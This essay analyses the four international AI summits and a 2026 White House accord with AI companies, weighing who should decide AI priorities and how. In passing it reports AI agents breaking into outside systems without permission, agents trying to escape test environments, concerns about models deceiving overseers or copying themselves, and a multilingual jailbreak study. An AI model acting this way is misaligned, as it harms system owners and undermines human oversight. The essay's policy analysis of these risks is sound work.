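American legislators heard from bereaved parents but rarely from teenagers or rejected job applicants. There have been similar complaints about who is heard in international AI policy. Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four AI summits, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. The Bletchley summit concentrated on catastrophic risks from the most capable models, and the New Delhi summit on access, development and investment. Some people see the change as a correction, since most countries had no part in setting the first agenda. Others think the summits lost their focus, to the benefit of states and companies that wanted fewer constraints.

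### Four declarations

| Summit | Governments that signed | Firms and civil society | Risks named | Main commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 40 industry organisations; selected academic and civil society groups | Catastrophic misuse or loss of control, cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation; also bias and privacy | Build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks; develop safety testing |
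| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | Selected guests; 16 organisations made safety pledges | Chemical and biological weapons, models that evade human oversight | Work out thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and the EU, out of over 100 represented | Signatories included a consumer group, research institutes and one AI company | Threats to reliable information, market concentration, digital divides, energy use, effects on jobs | A platform for public-interest AI; observatories on energy and jobs |
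| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries and the EU | AI developers made two voluntary commitments | "Security aspects", demands on energy and resources | Voluntary charters, guidelines and platforms for sharing AI resources |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It also called human rights, fairness, bias and privacy critically important, but the joint agenda at the end covers only frontier risks. The agenda is the better guide to the participating governments' priorities, because governments can list a concern without committing to act on it.

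A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten governments, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China, India and the five African and Latin American countries that had signed the declaration are not on that list.

In Seoul, ministers described the severe risks more precisely. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) reproduces their statement, which China did not sign. They were concerned about models that could meaningfully help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and about models that could deceive their overseers or copy themselves without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for Paris. The Korea Times (2024)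 reports that 16 organisations also pledged that, if they could not mitigate the risks, they would not develop highly advanced AI that humans can't control. The summit made innovation and inclusivity goals alongside safety.

The Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains no thresholds. The signatories commended the earlier summits for their work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" but did not mention weapons or loss of control. Their six priorities included wider access to AI, good jobs and environmental sustainability. Nine countries also launched a platform to support public-interest projects.

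The signatories in New Delhi used the word "voluntary" ten times and never used "risk" in the declaration published by the Indian Ministry of External Affairs (2026). They took note of a charter for spreading AI resources, a collection of successful applications, a network of scientific institutions, and guidelines on reskilling workers. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) judged the week stronger on investment than on binding commitments. Its headline put the investment at $200 billion, while India's IT minister claimed more than $250 billion for infrastructure, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

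### Why Britain and the United States refused to sign in Paris

The British government said it agreed with much of the Paris statement but found it unclear on global governance and too weak on national security. Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated this in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. The American government gave no reasons, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (Shivaram, 2025). The Law Gazette concluded that the two countries had apparently refused to sign for opposite reasons.

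*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions wide speculation that the Americans disliked the language on diversity and inclusivity. Consistent with this, the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which mentions neither diversity nor human rights.

They fit the British explanation less well. A year after rejecting the Paris text as too weak on security, Britain endorsed one that covers security in a few vague lines. When Britain rejected the Paris text, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, already found it hard to see what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it was following the Trump administration. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal because it kept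 open opportunities to work with American partners.

Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye had also signed at Bletchley Park but are missing from the Paris list.

### The case for a correction

Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 trade unions, rights groups, researchers and campaigners published an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They wrote that "communities and workers most affected by AI have been marginalised by the Summit". Their concerns included dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling of loan applicants, biometric surveillance and discredited forms of predictive policing. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, quotes them calling the summit a "closed door event" overly focused on remote existential risks. The signatories also objected that the companies building frontier systems were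 seeking to shape the rules.

The organisers had chosen a small meeting. Matt Clifford, who helped plan it, cited the size of the venue and the wish for a focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). The UK government wrote in its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that participants would be those "who have already done thinking in this area". This criterion is sensible for choosing people to check a safety test but poor for choosing people to decide which risks matter most, because it favours those already working on the organisers' topic.

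Later summits brought in more countries. The published lists show five African, Latin American and Caribbean signatories at Bletchley Park, five among the ministers in Seoul, 11 in Paris and 25 in New Delhi. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said everyone had accepted the aim of "democratising" AI resources so that the technology could reach all of society (The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026)). A country with no frontier developer to regulate may reasonably care more about access to AI than about testing thresholds.

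Including more countries can also make safety work better. One commitment made in New Delhi was to improve tests of AI systems in under-represented languages, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated a set of harmful requests into several languages, such as Zulu, and GPT-4 engaged with 79% of the requests in at least one of them. Tests only in English would have missed this weakness.

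But the summits did not make the correction that the letter called for, which was to pay attention to people whom AI was already harming. The New Delhi declaration does not mention discrimination, surveillance or dismissal by algorithm. The Bletchley signatories had at least named bias and privacy. The Paris statement came closest, with its references to human rights, working conditions and market concentration.

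New participants probably did not cause the change of agenda, either. Innovation and inclusivity became official goals in Seoul, where the group of governments was about the same size as at Bletchley Park and no more diverse. Although most countries had no part in the first agenda, the Bletchley signatories included China, India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria, and together they governed most of the world's people.

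### The case for a loss of focus

According to RUSI, the AI safety community came to Paris expecting governments to respect the work begun at Bletchley Park even if priorities shifted. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, told the BBC that Britain's refusal to sign risked undercutting its credibility on safe and ethical AI. Vance, by contrast, said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called Vance's remarks a "much-needed paradigm shift".

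Business groups liked the change, but Carpenter and Moss would ask what companies did to bring it about. Other plausible causes include a new American president, who had taken office three weeks before the Paris summit, and host governments with their own plans for AI industries. The 2023 letter also accused companies of benefiting from talk of catastrophe, and later critics accused them of benefiting when the talk stopped. Both could be true if companies prefer voluntary safety promises to regulation but would most like to have neither. But if someone treats every possible agenda as evidence of capture, nothing could disprove their theory.

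The abandoned thresholds are better evidence of a loss of focus. Ministers from 27 countries had set themselves a specific task and a deadline, and the Paris statement contains neither the finished thresholds nor a new date. They could have continued this work while inviting more countries and discussing jobs and energy. Negotiators have limited time, but a short paragraph on thresholds would have displaced little else.

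### Who counts as affected

Under the representation standard, everyone a decision affects should have a voice in it. In a 2007 paper, the political philosopher Robert Goodin found this principle hard to limit, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, and that depends on who its members are and which options they consider. A worker dismissed by an algorithm seems to have little at stake in a summit that can only choose between two ways of testing frontier models. But if the summit could also have agreed rules on such dismissals, its failure to consider them affects her.

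Goodin concludes that the principle should cover everyone who might be affected by any option the group could consider, which for many decisions means practically everyone in the world. He accepts that giving them all a vote may be impossible, so he considers alternatives such as limiting what a group may do to outsiders or making it compensate them. For AI, a compensation rule could let countries with frontier developers set their own priorities but require them to pay for the damage their companies cause abroad.

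Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey suggest that people should have power in proportion to their stakes. This makes the principle easier to apply, because a rejected loan applicant would count for more than someone who will never need a loan. However, measuring stakes requires estimating how bad each risk is, and people disagree about that. If a model could kill everyone, every living person has an enormous stake in its regulation, but if it can't, the people affected are mostly those it treats unfairly today. A summit would therefore need a rough ranking of the risks before it could decide who should help rank them.

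### Presence, interests and influence

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguishes standing for people by resembling them from acting for them, which means serving their interests while remaining responsive to their wishes. A minister from Nairobi may resemble other Kenyans more than a minister from London does, but this alone doesn't show that he acts for a Kenyan content moderator. The governments of Iran and Myanmar endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but their citizens cannot freely vote them out, so the endorsements gave those citizens little voice.

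Civil society groups vary in the same way. The TUC, the British union federation that helped to coordinate the 2023 letter, has 48 member unions with 5.5 million members, who can vote for their unions' leaders. A research institute may know more about automated dismissals and can serve workers' interests, but it isn't answerable to workers because nobody outside it chooses its leaders.

ARTICLE 19, a freedom-of-expression group, complained in its statement *UK* that only a very few selected civil society representatives were at Bletchley Park. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes the AI Now Institute, an American research body critical of large technology companies. The institute also signed the letter, so it thought the process had marginalised the people most affected even though it had a place at the summit.

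Participants have an effective voice only if what they say can change the result. The British government gathered feedback from hundreds of stakeholders before the Bletchley summit, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, and the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) calls the summit's discussion "broad and inclusive". Neither statement shows that anyone's comments changed the agenda. Sherry Arnstein, an American planner, argued in 1969 that consultation is a form of tokenism when nothing ensures that officials will act on what they hear.

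Even a much larger meeting can leave participants with little to decide. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, officials sent EU delegations the text "to be adopted" there, according to the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Diplomats usually settle such texts in advance, but doing so probably left participants from the more than 100 countries in Paris with almost no chance to change the priorities by speaking at the summit.

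In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose giving stakeholders more power as risk rises, from public comments and hearings for low-risk systems to citizen panels for medium-risk ones and shared decisions with vetoes for high-risk ones. Vetoes would make participation effective, but they would also protect the status quo. Industry is one of the seven stakeholder groups, so a company might be able to block a safety rule that everyone else wanted. Sahoo and Chhawacharia admit that it is unclear how to identify and legitimise the representatives of affected communities.

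### Companies and future people

Forty industry and related organisations attended the Bletchley Park summit, half of them based in the United States (UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023)). Eleven companies joined the leaders' session in Seoul, according to ANKASAM's *World Leaders Adopt Seoul Declaration at AI Seoul Summit*. On a literal reading of the principle, companies are stakeholders like any others, because rules on AI affect them, sometimes severely, and their engineers know things about the models that nobody else does.

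But a company's interests are those of its owners, employees and customers, who already count as people. Giving the company a further voice counts some of them twice. Companies also have lobbyists and money, and can threaten to move elsewhere. It therefore seems better to consult them about what models can do and what a rule would cost, and to let others rank the risks. A meeting between ten companies and ten governments about testing fits this role as long as it covers only how to test, not which dangers to test for.

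Future people have the opposite problem, since they have a great deal at stake but cannot speak. The New Delhi signatories wrote of the world that "future generations will inherit", but anyone who speaks for those generations has to guess what they want. A longtermist would expect people in 2150 to care most that humanity survived this century, while an Indian minister might say they will be grateful for faster growth. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who can review public bodies and make recommendations but can't overrule them. A similar official for AI would have less to guess if they could object only to decisions that later people cannot reverse, since later people can change everything else themselves.

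### How the choice of participants changes the ranking

Who attends the summits matters partly because different groups rate AI's risks differently. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 56% of American adults were highly concerned that AI would lead to job losses, compared with 25% of AI experts. In both groups, 55% were highly concerned about biased decisions. The public was therefore about equally worried about job losses and bias, whereas the experts were much more worried about bias than about job losses. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) cites two further studies that found significant differences in how stakeholder groups identify and rate risks.

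A hypothetical panel shows how much these differences can matter. Its security specialists each rate AI-assisted weapons at 9 out of 10 and unfair dismissal at 4, while its union representatives rate weapons at 6 and dismissal at 8. With three specialists and seven union representatives, weapons rank first, with an average of 6.9 against 6.8. If another union representative replaces one specialist, dismissal ranks first, by 7.2 to 6.6. Neither group's ratings have changed, so whoever selects the panel can determine the ranking.

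Barnett and colleagues found a related effect when they simulated the choice of policies. Lay people had proposed 31 measures against political manipulation with AI, such as requiring news publishers to disclose their use of it. A search program looked for the best combinations among about two billion, using the score

score = α × reduction in harm − β × cost + γ × public support

Lay people rated how much they supported each measure. The four researchers estimated the costs, and a language model trained to match lay people's judgments estimated the reduction in harm. When the program weighted support, cost and harm reduction equally, it selected a few cheap and popular measures. When it prioritized harm reduction, it selected many more.

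Some measures depend heavily on these weights. Lay people gave teaching digital literacy in schools about 18 out of 21 points for support, but the researchers put it in their highest cost category for feasible measures. Whether an official adopts it might therefore depend on whether they give priority to public support or to cost. The simulation covers policies, not risks, and its lay participants were online workers who did not represent any country's population. It shows that someone has to choose how much lay and expert opinion should count, and that this choice can change the outcome.

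Different ratings don't show that either group is wrong. Specialists probably know more about how weapons work, and workers probably know more about how employers use software to fire people. A good procedure would let each group tell the other the facts it knows before either votes on anything that depends on values.

### The United Nations alternative

The Paris signatories reaffirmed their commitment to two UN bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which separate factual advice from political discussion. The General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, set up both in August 2025.

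The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an institution. The UN invited applications, and the Secretary-General proposed a list with regional and gender balance, which the General Assembly approved in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, objecting that the UN was exceeding its mandate. The panel's task is to summarise the evidence each year without recommending particular policies.

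The Dialogue is open to every member state and to companies, researchers and civil society. The General Assembly scheduled its first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, and asked the panel to present its findings there. Unlike the summits, the Dialogue has no host choosing whom to invite, so a small country can attend even if it isn't known for its earlier thinking about AI.

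In principle, this division of work is better than Bletchley's. A panellist from Senegal doesn't speak for Senegal, but she may notice problems that the other 39 have missed, and governments can then argue about priorities in the Dialogue. But the Dialogue cannot bind anyone, so the countries with the most advanced AI companies can listen to the others and then ignore them, which would leave the rest of the world with little influence.

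### Verdicts on the shift

The Paris summit had mixed results by the expected-harm standard. The experts in the Delphi study gave high scores to false information, power centralisation, environmental harm and unemployment, all of which are close to themes in the Paris statement. But they thought catastrophe was most likely to come from dangerous capabilities and weapons, which the statement leaves out. Wider access to AI can also prevent harm. If cheap diagnostic tools saved 100,000 lives, they would do more good than an agreement that cut the risk of human extinction by one in 100,000, which would save an expected 80,000 lives among people now alive. Nobody has estimated either effect for these summits. Dropping the thresholds still looks like a mistake, because finishing them would have taken little effort.

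A longtermist would regard the shift as a serious loss, though perhaps not a total one. A future treaty against catastrophic AI would need the cooperation of countries that were not at Bletchley Park, and those countries may be more willing to join if earlier meetings took their concerns seriously.

The procedural standard gives no strong reason to prefer either agenda. Elected governments may change their priorities, and American voters had just chosen a new president. But the four texts that government representatives signed weren't binding, and the public couldn't follow most of the negotiations. A fair procedure would require at least published reasons and some way to challenge the result. The General Assembly had a clearer mandate for its decisions than any of the summits had for theirs.

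A defender of the rights-based standard would have criticised the Bletchley agenda for setting aside people already harmed by AI, but would object even more to the New Delhi declaration. The New Delhi signatories offered people tools and training but did not mention their rights against those who use AI to monitor, reject or dismiss them.

The later summits did better than Bletchley Park by the representation standard because many more governments took part. But most of the added representation went to states, and the governments of states with weak democracies or growing AI industries may not want what their citizens want. The Paris organisers let a consumer group and a few other organisations sign the statement, but only governments and intergovernmental bodies endorsed the text in New Delhi. To meet the standard, a future host would have to let unions, users' groups and similar bodies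 propose agenda items months before the summit, and publicly explain why it rejected any proposal.

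## The White House Accord of 2026 and the demand for a legitimate procedure

Dozens of governments negotiated the summit declarations, but only President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a text on AI risks. They signed it on 29 September 2026 at a White House meeting that began as a closed-door lunch, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is Trump's new official term for AI. The accord leaves the companies to police themselves. Someone who accepts the procedural standard may object to that even if every measure in the accord is sensible, because the standard concerns who decides, how they decide and who can hold them to account.

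### Four layers of controls

The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out, the signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from hacking into other systems.
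2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The first layer shows the signatories' priorities. It names cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and hacking by the models themselves, but not discrimination, privacy or children's safety. The wording "around areas like" allows a company to add other risks, though a company short of time will probably start with those listed.

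In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding agreements for CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States, criticises the accord's wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, the former official writes, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The signatories use "will" only where they promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They make a firmer promise in a later sentence, quoted in the Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. The companies are "committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it, but the promise has no deadline and no penalty for breaking it.

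Each company chooses its own auditor, as Londono (2026) notes in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and companies do not have to publish what their auditors find.

The auditor's task is also limited to checking whether the controls are "operating as intended". Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests of AI agents a month, and in 2% of them the agent tries to reach a system outside the test. Controls designed to stop 95% of these attempts would let ten succeed each month. An auditor who finds ten break-ins should report that the controls work as intended. The company alone decides whether ten a month is acceptable, which is a question about priorities.

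Several executives attended the meeting without signing, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

### How the accord came about

The accord followed a summer in which AI agents repeatedly broke into systems without permission. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic reported four cases of its own, Mascellino writes, and Meta disclosed one too. In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for companies to pace the development of new models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. A letter from AI companies' employees and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic added to the pressure. Trump repeatedly called the warnings a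 "hoax".

The heads of three of the six companies had said publicly that development should slow down, but none of the four layers deals with its pace. This is a striking omission from a joint commitment, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, whereas each company could have hired an auditor without the others.

The accord also looks like a retreat by the government. In June Trump had ordered a voluntary system under which officials would examine frontier models before release. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the September approach as apparently going in the other direction. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to the president (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution"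 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

### From the signing to December

On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Five days later, he announced a group of officials called the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its three vice-chairs come from the FTC, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office.

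| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 October 2026 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force |
| 15 October | The force holds its first meeting and sets up three committees, a risk study and a working group on the accord |
| 5 November | The Justice Department announces its own AI task force |
| 3 December | Officials and the six companies agree on dates for carrying out the accord |
| 31 December | Deadline for each company to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce controls |
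| 31 January 2027 | Deadline for minimum internal standards; target date for board committees to review compliance |
| February 2027 | The force's report to Trump is due |

The December dates make the accord much more concrete, because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, if the company discloses it. But some of the wording is weaker, and the companies only "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadlines are also in an odd order, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards to audit.

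Clayton has taken a harder line than the accord. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible". He spoke after Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. The task force is considering whether to make companies report such incidents. Its report will also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that the task force lacks a strategy backed by congressional authority. A mandatory reporting rule passed by Congress would address part of her objection.

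### Why procedures might matter

A fair procedure may be valuable in itself because it treats the people subject to a decision as equals. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund objects that this can't be the whole explanation. A coin toss also gives every side the same chance, but nobody would want to choose safety rules that way. People also expect a procedure to have some tendency to find good answers.

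Estlund also argues that a decision can be legitimate without being correct. If only correct decisions were legitimate, people would have no reason to accept any decision they thought was wrong. He compares democratic laws to jury verdicts. Juries sometimes convict innocent people, but a jailer should normally respect a verdict because trials tend to find the truth in a way that people with different outlooks can accept. A democratic decision has authority for the same sort of reason, even when mistaken, as long as democracy does better than chance.

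This bears on the accord because the companies know far more about frontier models than legislators do. Estlund answers claims of expert authority by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" An engineer's knowledge qualifies her to say how often a control fails, but it doesn't entitle her employer to decide how much danger other people should live with. The companies could reply that legislators understand AI too poorly to decide better than chance, in which case Estlund's argument would give legislators no authority either. But legislators have managed to regulate aircraft and medicines by hiring people who understand them.

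The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes legitimacy through citizens' participation from legitimacy through results that serve them. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt, also a political scientist, added a third kind, through the conduct of those who govern, such as whether they are open, competent, accountable and willing to listen. She argues that good conduct can't make up for missing participation or poor results, but that secretive or corrupt conduct can discredit both participation and results.

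The accord has some legitimacy through participation, since voters elected Trump and presidents may negotiate with companies. But he used no power that Congress had given him to set safety rules, and nobody elected the six executives. As for conduct, Trump published the text, but the public had no part in writing it. Its defenders will have to rely mainly on its results, which it is too early to judge.

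### Daniels and Sabin's four conditions

In the late 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a test for whether American health insurers set limits on care legitimately. An insurer can't pay for every treatment, and people disagree about whether to put the sickest patients first or those who would benefit most. Daniels and Sabin thought no principle acceptable to everyone would settle such disputes, so they asked what would make the limits legitimate even to patients who lost out. AI companies are in a similar position because they too are private bodies that make decisions about other people's safety.

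The test has four conditions. The decision and the reasons for it must be public. Fair-minded people must be able to accept those reasons as relevant to meeting people's needs with limited resources. There must be a way to challenge the decision and revise it in light of new evidence. Someone must enforce the other three conditions.

The accord only partly meets the condition of publicity. Anyone can read the text, and the signatories explain in general terms that they want to build trust, but they don't explain why the list includes hacking and biosecurity and leaves out discrimination. Their claim that the four layers will give the public confidence is hard to accept when the public may never see an audit. Companies would have good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, but they could still publish the number of serious failures and say whether they had fixed them.

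The second condition is harder to apply because the signatories gave few reasons. Preventing break-ins and biological attacks is plainly relevant. So is the worry that heavy rules would delay useful products, which a patient waiting for a new drug might share. A company's wish to release a model before its rival would not count by itself, because the people who bear the risk have no reason to care which company wins. Under the accord, a board committee could approve a weak control for that reason without anyone outside the company finding out.

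People outside the companies have no way to appeal the companies' priorities. A firm whose servers an agent has damaged may be able to sue for its losses, but the court wouldn't reconsider those priorities. Under the accord, the signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the measures into law, and they will meet to update their standards, but only they take part in those meetings. The December talks added officials, who at least answer to an elected president.

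Daniels and Sabin's enforcement test allows voluntary regulation, provided that it works. An industry association that published members' failures and expelled repeat offenders might be enough, but the accord creates nothing of the kind. Londono suggests that the FTC might punish companies that break their public promises, and Clayton has said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing (CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*). FTC enforcement is a real possibility because American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and more specific promises would make it more likely. But the FTC would judge whether a company had kept its promises, so a company can avoid punishment by promising very little.

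An insurer that published excellent reasons for its decisions and ran a generous appeals process could meet all four conditions without any authority from the public. The conditions are therefore best seen as a test of conduct, and a body that passes it still needs a mandate from another source.

### A mandate by statute in Illinois

Illinois gave its rules such a mandate. In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed a law regulating developers of frontier models. Legislators in both chambers had to vote on it publicly, and voters can remove those legislators. The companies it covers must obey whether or not they agree, courts can review it, and a later legislature can amend it. If Estlund is right, these features give even a company that thinks the law is mistaken a reason to comply, although they don't make the law wise.

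California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed exactly a year before the accord, shows how binding wording differs from "believe" and "should". It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. Companies can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is little money for a company worth hundreds of billions, but a court can establish that it broke the law.

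A state law has weaknesses under the same standard. Legislators don't have to give reasons for their votes, so a statute can fail Daniels and Sabin's second condition while meeting the others. Companies lobby state legislatures too. Illinois has about 12.7 million people, but the models its law covers have users all over the world, and a user in Texas may benefit or suffer from a law they had no vote on. Congress could set rules with a mandate from the whole country, but its failure to act doesn't take away a state's authority to protect its own residents.

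The federal government may nevertheless challenge such laws. *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), by the law firm Bracewell, explains that the Justice Department's new group takes over the work of a task force announced in January, which came out of the 2025 executive order against state AI laws. The new group will also coordinate the department's enforcement against the misuse of AI and advise on proposals that avoid "burdensome regulation". The department might therefore hold companies to their voluntary promises while also suing states that make similar duties compulsory.

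### What the public wants

The public seems to favour stronger action than the accord. The Straits Times reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September 2026, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Many Americans were already worried in May 2023, when 61% said in another Reuters/Ipsos poll that AI could threaten civilisation.

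Yet only about half a percent of people in Gallup polls name AI or the advancement of technology as the country's most important issue, according to AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of these people have something mundane in mind, such as a data centre near their home. They conclude that concern about AI is high but its salience is low, meaning that people call it worrying when an interviewer brings it up but few rank it above other issues.

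A government shouldn't infer from the Gallup figure that voters want it to do nothing. Very few people would name aviation safety as the most important issue either, but nearly everyone expects somebody to inspect aircraft. The figure is better evidence that a politician who neglects AI safety risks few votes today, even if most voters would prefer her to act.

Low salience also affects who has influence. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that organised business gets its way most often on issues voters pay little attention to. On those issues, politicians depend heavily on managers' expertise, and journalists have little reason to investigate. If he is right, the gap between concern and salience makes a procedure open to outsiders more important, because elections alone will do little to correct a bad decision about AI.

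Agreement with polls is also different from authorisation by an elected body. The 55% who favoured slowing down did not have to say by how much, which models they meant or what they would give up. A legislature must settle these questions, and its members answer for the result. It may lawfully reject majority opinion in polls, and a president may not claim new powers because a poll agrees with him. Polls still matter under the procedural standard as evidence of whether officials are listening. When a government acts against a clear and lasting majority, it owes the public an especially good explanation.

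Some people think elections themselves set the wrong priorities because voters don't reward preparation for disasters. In 2009, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that spending on disaster relief won votes for the president's party in American presidential elections but spending on preparedness did not, although they estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Narayanan and Kapoor give a similar explanation for the neglect of pandemics. A 2019 expert report put the cost of adequate preparation for pandemics at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels and commissions have made recommendations since the 2009 influenza pandemic, but governments never carried out most of them.

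If voters behave the same way towards AI, an elected government will do too little until something terrible happens. This is a serious objection to Estlund's version of the procedural standard, because the error would be predictable and not just an occasional wrong verdict. It might seem to justify leaving the matter to experts or the companies.

Voters can't easily tell useful preparation from a favour to contractors, since in both cases the visible result may be that nothing happens. Their refusal to reward preparation is partly a sensible response to poor information, which public audits would improve. Legislatures can also bind themselves in advance, for instance by creating an agency with long-term funding and a legal duty to prepare. Handing the decision to companies wouldn't solve the problem, because a company bears only part of the damage from a catastrophe and faces commercial pressure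 every quarter. It may be even less inclined to prepare than a politician who faces an election every few years.

### Who captured whom

In October 2025, Sacks had explained the warnings differently, accusing Anthropic on X of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blaming it for the spread of state AI laws. On this theory, a large company frightens legislators into passing rules that smaller rivals can't afford. A $20 million audit would cost 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 40% for a start-up with $50 million. Similar accusations spread after Coxon's resignation in September 2026.

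The theory is coherent, and companies in older industries have behaved this way. Whether it applies here depends largely on whom the rules cover. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is of little use for holding back start-ups. Carpenter and Moss would also ask for proof of intent, and a company's warnings don't prove that it means to harm its rivals. Sacks's praise for the accord is at least consistent with his charge, because voluntary audits impose no costs on companies that haven't signed.

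Critics of the accord make the opposite charge, that self-policing is itself capture. They can point to the light terms the companies obtained and to political donations. People who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest personal donations of 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who signed the accord, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million, The Straits Times reports. The shift from government examination of models in June to self-policing in September also needs explaining.

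These facts justify an investigation, but they don't show that the companies caused the shift. Trump had his own reasons for avoiding rules, since he regards American dominance in AI as part of his legacy. The companies also wanted different things, and Amodei was asking for a slower pace when he signed. Proving that the companies were responsible would require evidence about who drafted the text and which stronger provisions were removed.

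The government's own inquiry may not give a neutral answer. CNA reports that Sacks will lead the Super Intelligence Force's risk study. He may do it fairly, but he is a venture capitalist and has already accused a leading source of AI warnings of acting in bad faith. Under the procedural standard, the force should let people with other views join the study and publish its evidence so that readers can check his conclusions.

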